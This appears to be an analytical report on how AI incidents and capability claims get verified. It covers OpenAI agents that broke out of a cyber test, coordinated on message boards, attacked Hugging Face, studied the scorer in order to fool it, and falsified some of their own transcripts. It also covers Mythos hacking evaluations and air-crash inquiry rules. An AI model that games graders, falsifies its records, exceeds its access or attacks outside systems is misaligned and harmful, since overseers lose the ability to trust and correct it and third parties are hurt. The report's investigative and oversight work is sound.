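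The common account is that agents stuck on such tasks went to Hugging Face to steal the answers. Hugging Face reached this conclusion in its post-mortem but made clear that it was an inference. OpenAI had said on 21 July that "all evidence" pointed to the same conclusion.

Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need of stolen answers. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

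The evidence for this view is good but not conclusive. The researchers had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label their reasons. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Asked for each agent's main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt either to copy the answer or to learn how the scorer had treated it.

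OpenAI's own publications of 26 August differ in how they explain the agents' behaviour. The technical report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, also names the search for solutions as a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag and in many cases kept attacking because they thought it would not be enough. This addition is close to what Wijk and colleagues found. Someone who read only the technical report would have been left with the earlier explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions.

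The difference matters when judging how dangerous a model is. An agent that steals an answer has broken the rules to get a result, but one that studies its examiner in order to deceive it has started to work against the checks on its behaviour, and could defeat a verifier the same way. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents aimed to trick the automated scorer but showed no sign of trying to deceive people who might read their records.

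The two August reports are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents succeeded in falsifying those records. Many agents wanted to hide how they had obtained the flag, and some experimented with ways to falsify their transcripts. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them, though all of these were small, obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI had not noticed these cases. The outside researchers could not settle the question because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

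### The warnings OpenAI missed

Only OpenAI could say what its staff had noticed before the attack, and its account reflects poorly on the company. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

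On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and an investigation showed that they had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, wiping the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board running the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response had not understood how extensively the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

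OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its blog post of the same day, it uses "should have", which admits a mistake as well as a missed opportunity.

No other party has checked this history. Hugging Face could not see inside OpenAI, and the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the company's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The account embarrasses OpenAI, which is a reason to believe what it includes, but a company can admit to three missed warnings and omit others. OpenAI also claims in its own favour, based on the same unpublished records, that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

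### How independent the outside researchers were

METR and Redwood took no fee from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to run their analysis. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and read transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. But the team had only three people, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

OpenAI set the dates the team could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first date because an agent first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and the second because the last serious attack on Hugging Face took place then. This range still excluded the message boards of May and early June, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts the team read came from 7 July or later.

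The questions were also negotiated. In late July METR had published an outline of what an independent investigation should cover after an AI system misbehaves, and it wanted such investigations to reach root causes. Six of the seven questions in the agreement with OpenAI resemble ones in that outline. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour, which invited an answer that would place part of the blame on a test that OpenAI had not built. The agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

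OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the team to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in a private draft, and withheld details of the main model's training. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in places they mark. That statement is useful because the team could have refused to make it, but outsiders still have to take it on trust.

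#### Conclusions that moved with the data

The best argument against a quick verdict is in the researchers' diary of their work. During their first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. When OpenAI invited them back in early August, they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could match only three of the messages to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the researchers' transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

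The team had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI said this would take much more time, and the researchers agreed to go ahead with what they had as long as they could state its limits. After the second draft described the gap, OpenAI produced about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team had already seen. The researchers repeated their test with 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They could now put events in order and follow projects from one agent to another. They also discovered that agents had successfully falsified some entries in their own records, which an earlier search had missed.

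If the researchers had published after the first visit, they would have had less than a third of the story and could not have been sure that anything was missing. A fuller account did not emerge until 26 August, nearly six weeks after Hugging Face's first announcement. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, when the only public explanation of the agents' motive was one that Wijk and colleagues later disputed.

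#### An OpenAI model as the analyst

There were more than a thousand transcripts, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. That was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. It powered about 5% of the agents involved, and an unreleased research model powered nearly all the rest.

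The researchers report that the model overlooked a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had.

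OpenAI also used AI models to review the agents' reasoning, which creates a risk of common-source error. The two August reports may share blind spots even where different people wrote them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 partly by accident, but this gave the inquiry one analysis from a model that OpenAI had not made. METR and Redwood could have asked for a second model to read a sample of the transcripts, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to show its secrets to a competitor's product.

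#### The pull of future access

In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. During the investigation, they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this concern affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by its substantive claims.

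Few investigators would admit this in print. The admission makes the report more trustworthy because it tells readers where to be careful, but less trustworthy because it describes a mild form of capture through access. OpenAI did not have to make threats or ask for gentler wording, because the researchers already knew they would need to be invited again.

### A good precedent, and the case against it

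METR and Redwood call the exercise an excellent precedent, with good reason. No law required OpenAI to cooperate, but it let outsiders in during its own investigation, before it had a finished account that they could only endorse or reject. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised the limits on its models so that the team could process them. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied more data, even though the first draft could have gone out with a warning.

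Critics replied that the researchers had accepted terms that kept them from finding the cause. The agents' habit of leaving messages for other agents began in May, before the dates the researchers were allowed to examine, so a report on July could describe the habit but not explain its origin. The critics argued that METR should have insisted on the earlier records and, if OpenAI refused, withdrawn publicly. OpenAI had already announced the outside review, so a withdrawal would have embarrassed it, which gave METR some leverage. By staying, the critics said, METR lent its name to an account that OpenAI had shaped by choosing the documents.

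The critics are right about the cause, and the report says that root causes were out of scope. But they go too far if they mean that the team saw nothing of how the July attack began. The team had the records of the agent that founded the July message board and could follow that agent's reasoning step by step. At the team's request, OpenAI also supplied one transcript from 26 June, which showed an earlier board already in use. A walkout would have left OpenAI's technical report, with its simpler account of the motive, as the only report on 26 August.

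Neither side can cite a rule that entitled the researchers to the earlier records. A company that invites investigators can set the dates their investigation covers, and if they refuse, it may invite someone less demanding next time. A law that relied on outside verifiers, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would, could take the choice of dates and questions away from the company.

OpenAI's report has gaps too. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that the report omits the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's post-mortem, which included code and evidence from the company's systems. Wijk and colleagues wrote, in general terms, that OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. Without the full wording, outsiders cannot judge how far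 the agents departed from the instructions.

### Errors the overlap caught, and errors it could not

Some corrections came from separate evidence. Hugging Face's records led OpenAI to discover that its agents were to blame, and also established the dates of the attack. Journalists and the companies involved together corrected another point. Reuters reported on 28 July that the agents had reached the systems of Modal, a cloud company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, recounts that Hugging Face amended its post-mortem the next day to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal itself. The agents had got into a program that one of Modal's customers had left unprotected.

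The correction on motive was different because Wijk and colleagues reached it by reinterpreting records that OpenAI already had. This is a benefit of a second verifier, and here it changed the interpretation of the event.

On several important points, however, the later reports rely on OpenAI's statements. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and the wipe of the first message board on 6 July. The researchers' test with 100 messages checked for completeness, but only by comparing one set of OpenAI records with another. OpenAI had also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to edit it. The researchers think it unlikely that the agents edited it, but cannot rule it out.

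An investigator could have run a stronger test by taking a random sample of the thousands of actions Hugging Face had recorded from its own servers and the outside computer, and looking for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. If many were missing, OpenAI's set was incomplete, whatever the company had attested. Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' published timelines for some of the technical detail of the break-in, and their analysis agreed with Hugging Face about when the agents lost access. A systematic comparison would have required both companies to give the same person access to their raw logs, and no one had the authority to order that.

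### Investigators with powers of their own

Some of those who later took up the incident did have such authority, at least formally. A letter had asked the US government to investigate, and Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement at the start. The FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked about it. A criminal inquiry could obtain records by court order. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. A prosecutor would have to address intent, however, because no one at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack.

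The Senate inquiry could go further back than METR and Redwood did because a Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. It could ask for the records of May and June and question the staff who decided on 27 June to let the test continue. But the committee answers to politicians and can drop a subject when the majority loses interest. State attorneys general have a narrower power to demand documents when they suspect a breach of state law, such as a consumer-protection statute. The incident fits such laws awkwardly because OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Representative Greg Casar asked for logs, but a single member of the House cannot compel a company to hand them over, so his request depended on OpenAI's goodwill, as METR's had.

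Reporters cannot compel anyone to cooperate either, but no agreement limited what they could investigate. Press investigations found more affected websites, which METR and Redwood had been unable to investigate because their terms excluded targets that were not steps towards Hugging Face. A website's owner can check the site's logs without OpenAI's permission, and can contradict OpenAI if the company's list of affected services is incomplete.

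The European Commission has the widest powers of all. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

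The Commission would not need an invitation to investigate on those terms, and OpenAI could not limit the investigation to 18 days. The scope of such an investigation is still uncertain. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and this may give the Commission a stronger claim to see the records.

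## National AI institutes: the Claude Mythos claims and the US halt on publishing

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to everyone. The warning was about the model's abilities, and there was no incident with logs to examine, so a verifier needed access to the model itself, and Anthropic decided who got it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and published its results. Its American counterpart, CAISI, seems to have tested a successor in June, but by then the Trump administration had told it to stop publishing its assessments.

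### Anthropic's claims and Washington's response

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had improved greatly both at finding flaws in software and at developing exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to crash a program or run an attacker's own code. An attacker needs both abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, treats them separately.

Anthropic's researchers worried most about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete attack. They gave this as one of the main reasons for holding back a general release. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations early access to find flaws in important software before attackers did.

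Anonymous officials told E&E News that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was unhappy with the pace of Washington's response, and that he and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross disagreed about their roles. In early May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. A draft executive order would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, but President Trump postponed it hours before the planned signing, CyberScoop reported.

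### What the British institute tested

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a flag, much as in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

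Such tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

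Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A model that succeeds anywhere between about 7% and 65% of the time could plausibly finish 3 of 10. A bigger limitation is that the tests were unrealistic. The simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether well-defended networks were at risk.

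In May AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A finding about a model can therefore go out of date in a month. A developer could also submit an older version to get a milder verdict.

Small differences between AISI's scores mean little. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that model scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%, according to Digital Today. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%. Different tasks or new runs could explain the change, but at 4.4 percentage points it is larger than GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead, so an official could not safely rank the two models on these scores.

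### Partners, outsiders and CAISI

The Glasswing partners tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software, which AISI's published results did not cover. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity so far. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 6,202 of them were in open-source software, across more than 1,000 projects.

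This sort of evidence is unusually easy for others to check, because a program's maintainers can look for the flaw in their own code, though they need time to do so. Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and repair the flaws, so the total probably included many that no maintainer had confirmed. Anthropic had also chosen the partners and published the count itself. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, so more people could contradict the company.

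Epoch AI used public evidence from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so any score for it had to come from the company or from someone it had given access. An analyst relying on published scores can notice when a claim does not fit them, but has little chance of noticing that a score is false.

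CAISI's role is the hardest to establish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newer model in June. Anthropic's technical description of Mythos and Fable, a related model, lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI.

| Who checked | Access | What they tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full | Finding new flaws and developing exploits | Large improvement in both |
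| AISI | Direct, with Anthropic's consent | Set tasks and attacks on simulated networks | First model to finish a 32-step attack |
| Glasswing partners | Direct, by invitation | Search for flaws in real software | More than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May |
| Epoch AI | Public evidence only | Comparison of benchmark scores | Major advance in exploit development |
| CAISI | Direct, it seems, to a newer model | Unknown | None known |

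None of the published checks contradicted Anthropic, but they did not all test the same thing. AISI planted weaknesses in simulated networks for a model to find, while the partners looked for existing flaws in real programs. If the simulated networks were too easy, a count of flaws found in real programs would not reveal it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four separate checks of a single claim would be. None of the checks tested whether the model could break into a well-defended bank or power company, which was probably the question that mattered most to governments.

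### Developers' evidence in the UN panel's report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, warned in its preliminary report in mid-2026 that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities rested heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling. They wanted the panel to explain how it had corrected for this reliance.

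Tucker and colleagues also objected to how little the panel disclosed about its funding and internal disagreements. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. It presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. They added that none of this was evidence of capture.

In the panel's defence, developers often have the only measurements of their newest models, and a report without them would miss the most recent advances. The panel could still have said who produced each figure. This would matter in an emergency, because a minister who heard the same number from a company and a UN panel might mistake it for two independent findings.

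### The order to CAISI

President Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. Developers could now choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. The order's main provision on testing directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models (Budd, 2026). The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

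A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which identifies Cairncross as one of those officials. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models for the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may also have played a part.

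The security argument is sound for details that would help attackers, such as how to get round a model's safeguards. It doesn't apply to success rates, which nobody can use to carry out an attack and which AISI had already published for Mythos Preview. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators state the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous datasets and details of how they defeated safeguards.

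Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. He agreed with the administration about the security risks and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that researchers and companies benefit from open findings, and that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

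#### The 18-day suspension

Earlier in June, before Budd's letter, the Commerce Department had used an export-control directive to force Anthropic to disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It reversed the directive after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise both decisions as made at executive discretion, without a statutory process.

Verifiers of emergency claims exist for situations much like this one, and the government had one, CAISI, inside the department that gave the order. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's technical abilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before the shutdown. But the decision resulted from a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests appear to have had little effect on it.

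Because CAISI could not publish, outsiders could not check whether its results supported the shutdown. The halt either hid the administration's best evidence for the shutdown or kept the administration's own experts from publicly contradicting it.

#### The position since the summer

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge, and Fall resigned in July after three months. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the leadership changes and the block on reports. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration, in its AI plan, had told CAISI to study those models and publish as appropriate.

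The new testing arrangements are no more open. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement on the matter in September.

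By 8 November CAISI had a new name and an acting director but still no permanent head, and was not publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argue staff closer to the president might get more attention and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

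No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. But the US government can dismiss CAISI's director and decide which reports come out, so it has little need to change the findings. A draft bill would have CAISI license private auditors of AI models, which would expose them to the same government control unless Congress also protected CAISI's independence.

### What the public could still read

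CAISI did publish a joint assessment with AISI on 23 July, six weeks after the reported halt. It covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well behind the best American ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the strongest models managed on 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

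The exception may mean that the administration applied the halt selectively. A report that a Chinese model lags behind American ones is convenient for Washington, while a report on Mythos might not be. With one example, this is only a suspicion, and the report might equally have come out because a British partner was involved.

AISI also continued to publish on its own. In July it released results for the cyber abilities of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot released it for download. Developers continued to describe their own models, and OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities. Khanna's letter cites an August finding by outside researchers, which the joint assessment had not reported, that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

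In July, NIST, CAISI's parent institute, announced a separate testing platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, it will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. The platform may eventually replace some of what CAISI used to publish.

Having more than one institute therefore preserved much of the public's knowledge about what advanced models can do in a cyberattack. This worked because AISI had run its own tests and answered to a different government. An institute that had only received copies of CAISI's results could have faced the same restrictions, much as foreign delegates to an air-crash investigation may be unable to publish a report that the lead authority withholds.

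Other information had no second source, so the public lost CAISI's findings on censorship in Chinese models and never learned what the American government knew when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The information still being published also depends heavily on one institute in London, which needs American developers' consent to test their models before release. If the companies withdrew that consent, perhaps under pressure from Washington, outsiders would have to wait for a model's release or trust the developer.

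### Joint testing by the institutes

A second institute is most useful if someone can explain why its results differ from the first one's. Since 2024, an international network of AI institutes has run joint tests, partly to find out what causes such differences. The tests show that comparing findings takes a lot of work even when no one is in a hurry or has a reason to lie.

#### The first exercise

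The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama-3.1 405B, in October and November 2024. Anyone could download the model, so access was not a problem. Technical staff met every week. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, the US institute scored the model at 96.4%, the UK at 94.8% and Singapore at 89.9%. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the way their software picked the final answer out of the text. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. An official who saw only the original scores could not have known whether Singapore had found a weakness in the model or made a mistake.

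On a reading test, the three scored the same model at 82.7, 77.5 and 73.3. Nobody had made an error this time, but the American team, which got the highest score, had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. Such choices matter for an emergency claim because a team that uses poor instructions may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

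#### Larger groups and harder tests

Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, on AI agents, which had the same nine participants. The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise.

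Half of the third exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools into eight languages. Singapore then ran the main tests, and the other institutes labelled the results. This saved effort, but a fault in Singapore's set-up could have affected the results in every language.

People also disagreed about the labels, for example on whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two AI models graded the agents too. Depending on the language, one model's grades differed from the human grades in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%. Both models rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

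The other half dealt with hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on identical starting settings for two models, then varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or the available tools made no significant difference. Broken tests may have mattered more, since a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A verifier who missed such faults would underestimate the model's hacking ability.

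The published report itself contains a mistake. In the detailed results, a setting that makes output more random reduced the success of the model labelled E but not the one labelled F. The summary of key findings swaps the two models, and this error was published even though contributors from nine institutes worked on the exercise.

#### Two separate test set-ups

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a design closer to independent verification, tried by the AI institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The two institutes wrote 12 routine workplace tasks together and agreed on the main features of the agents and the grading criteria. Each then built its own test environment and ran every task in it. They deliberately kept the differences between the environments to see whether these affected the findings. None of the three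 agents they tested handled every task both correctly and safely.

This arrangement can expose a fault in either environment, but not a mistake in the tasks or criteria that both institutes used. The institutes also found that a weak agent can look safe because it fails before reaching any private data it could leak. They excluded such cases from the safety score and counted them separately. Otherwise, a verifier asked whether a model is dangerous could report good behaviour when the model had no chance to misbehave in the test.

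#### From common guidance to an emergency

The network took about 20 months to produce its first common guidance. It began work in November 2024, and CAISI (2026) reported a preliminary consensus after hosting a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The finished document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July 2026. Its guidance is that evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria but can adapt their instructions to each model when measuring the most it can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards or how to interpret results, all of which a verifier would need in a case like the Hugging Face attack.

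These periods are very long compared with an emergency. Even the first exercise, which used three public benchmarks and a model that all three institutes could run, took several weeks. An official with a day to decide whether to shut down a model cannot wait for three teams to compare their code.

The assessment of Kimi K3 shows that institutes can move faster when they have prepared in advance. AISI and CAISI published it seven days after Moonshot released the model. They already had an agreement to share research and testing, and AISI had built and used The Last Ones. But the quick assessment was incomplete, because technical limits on access to Kimi K3 restricted the institutes to a selection of tests. They also issued a joint finding, so the public had no second verdict to compare it with.

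Before an emergency, institutes could agree on the scoring and on what result would count as dangerous, while each kept a test of its own that the others had not seen. They could then publish separate findings without first spending weeks on definitions. A disagreement would still take time to explain, and the first exercise suggests that the teams would need each other's code and logs to explain it. They would therefore need permission in advance to exchange these, including any records that a developer or a government regards as secret.

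## EgyptAir 990 and Ethiopian Airlines 302: rival findings from the same evidence

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets out in advance who leads an air-crash inquiry, who may join it and what happens when they disagree, so investigators from different countries do not have to negotiate access to the evidence after each crash. Investigators working under these rules studied the same flight recorders after the crashes of EgyptAir 990 in 1999 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in 2019, but still published conflicting findings in both cases.

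### How Annex 13 divides the work

Under Annex 13, the state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. If the aircraft comes down in international waters, the state that registered it leads. The leading state can delegate all or part of the work to another state if both agree. The inquiry's only stated purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts decide blame and liability.

The accredited representatives of other states, such as the one where the aircraft was designed and built, can bring technical advisers from the companies involved, so Boeing engineers may arrive as part of an American delegation. But Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, told Congress that the state in charge of an investigation controls the release of all information about it.

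Accredited representatives have most influence at the end of an investigation, when their states can comment on the draft final report. According to training slides from ICAO, the UN aviation agency that maintains Annex 13, the lead investigator must send the draft to the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture, and to any other state that took part, and they have 60 days to comment. The lead investigator must then either amend the draft to include the substance of a state's comments or, if that state wishes, append them to the report. The pilots' federation IFALPA, in a 2026 summary of the rules, gives the comment period as 30 days, extendable to 60 on request.

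Jordan's regulator, CARC, whose rules follow Annex 13, allows a state to append comments only on specific technical points that the states could not agree on.

The lead investigator therefore writes the report but has no right to omit a dissenting state's objection. This protection is weak because the lead investigator also appends the objections. If it leaves one out, the dissenting state can do little except complain in public. Several of the bodies involved in the two inquiries had conflicts of interest, and both inquiries took place before a 2026 amendment to Annex 13 on such conflicts.

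### Why Egypt handed over its inquiry

EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767, left New York for Cairo at about 01:20 on 31 October 1999. Half an hour later it crashed into the Atlantic about 60 miles south of Nantucket, Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt was responsible for the investigation because the plane was registered there and had crashed in international waters.

Egypt handed the investigation to the United States the same day. The chairman of the Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority conferred with his counterpart at the NTSB, then faxed an authorisation for the American board to investigate. The practical case for this was strong. The wreckage lay in about 220 feet of water off the American coast, where the US Navy and Coast Guard could help to find and raise it. American controllers had handled the flight, American radar had tracked it, and an American company had built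 the aircraft.

The Egyptians soon became unhappy with the arrangement. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority wrote in its *Report of Investigation of Accident* that it had expected an equal partnership. Its investigators kept an office in Washington for about ten months, sat on the NTSB's working groups and had access to the data the board collected. But they complained that the NTSB often ignored their suggestions and left their questions unanswered, and that they often learned its views from the press.

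Egypt had given up custody of the evidence and the right to write the official finding, but it kept access to the recordings and test results and later used them to write a detailed rival account.

### The last two minutes of EgyptAir 990

The flight was long enough to need two crews. About 20 minutes after take-off, the relief crew's first officer persuaded the co-pilot to let him take over early. The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) sets out what the recorders captured next.

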